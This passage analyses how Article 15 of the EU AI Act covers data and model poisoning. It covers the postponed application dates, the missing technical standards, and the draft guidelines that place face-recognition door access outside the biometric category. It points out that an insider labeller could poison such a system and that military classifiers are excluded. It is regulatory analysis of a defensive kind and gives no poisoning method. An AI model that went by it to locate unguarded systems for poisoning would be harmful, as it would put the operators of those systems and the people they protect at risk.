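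Article 15 of the AI Act is the only one of these texts that will directly bind private suppliers in the European Union. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have security measures suited to their risks, including measures against data and model poisoning. The article refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", so it might be unclear whether this covers poisoning by an employee whose job is to label the pictures.

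The obligation is not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI in regulated products, it applies from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Suppliers therefore have no finished EU standard for showing that their protection against poisoning is adequate.

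Article 15 may not apply to most face-controlled doors. Annex III covers remote biometric identification, which works without a person's active involvement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a power plant camera that compares each visitor with a database of everyone allowed in. They place this system outside the category, even though it makes a one-to-many search, because security access to premises counts as verification. A ceiling camera that identifies passers-by would count as remote biometric identification. The Commission issued the draft for comment in May 2026 and does not seem to have published a final version.

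The classification follows the risk to people's rights, and a camera that someone knowingly faces intrudes less than one that watches a crowd. But the camera they knowingly face carries the greater risk of admitting an intruder. If a power plant uses a face-only search, Boris needs no card, and under the draft the system's supplier would have no duty under the Annex's biometrics heading to guard against poisoning. The Act also excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so Article 15 does not protect an army's friend-or-foe classifier either. In both cases the operator would have to write the protection into its contract.
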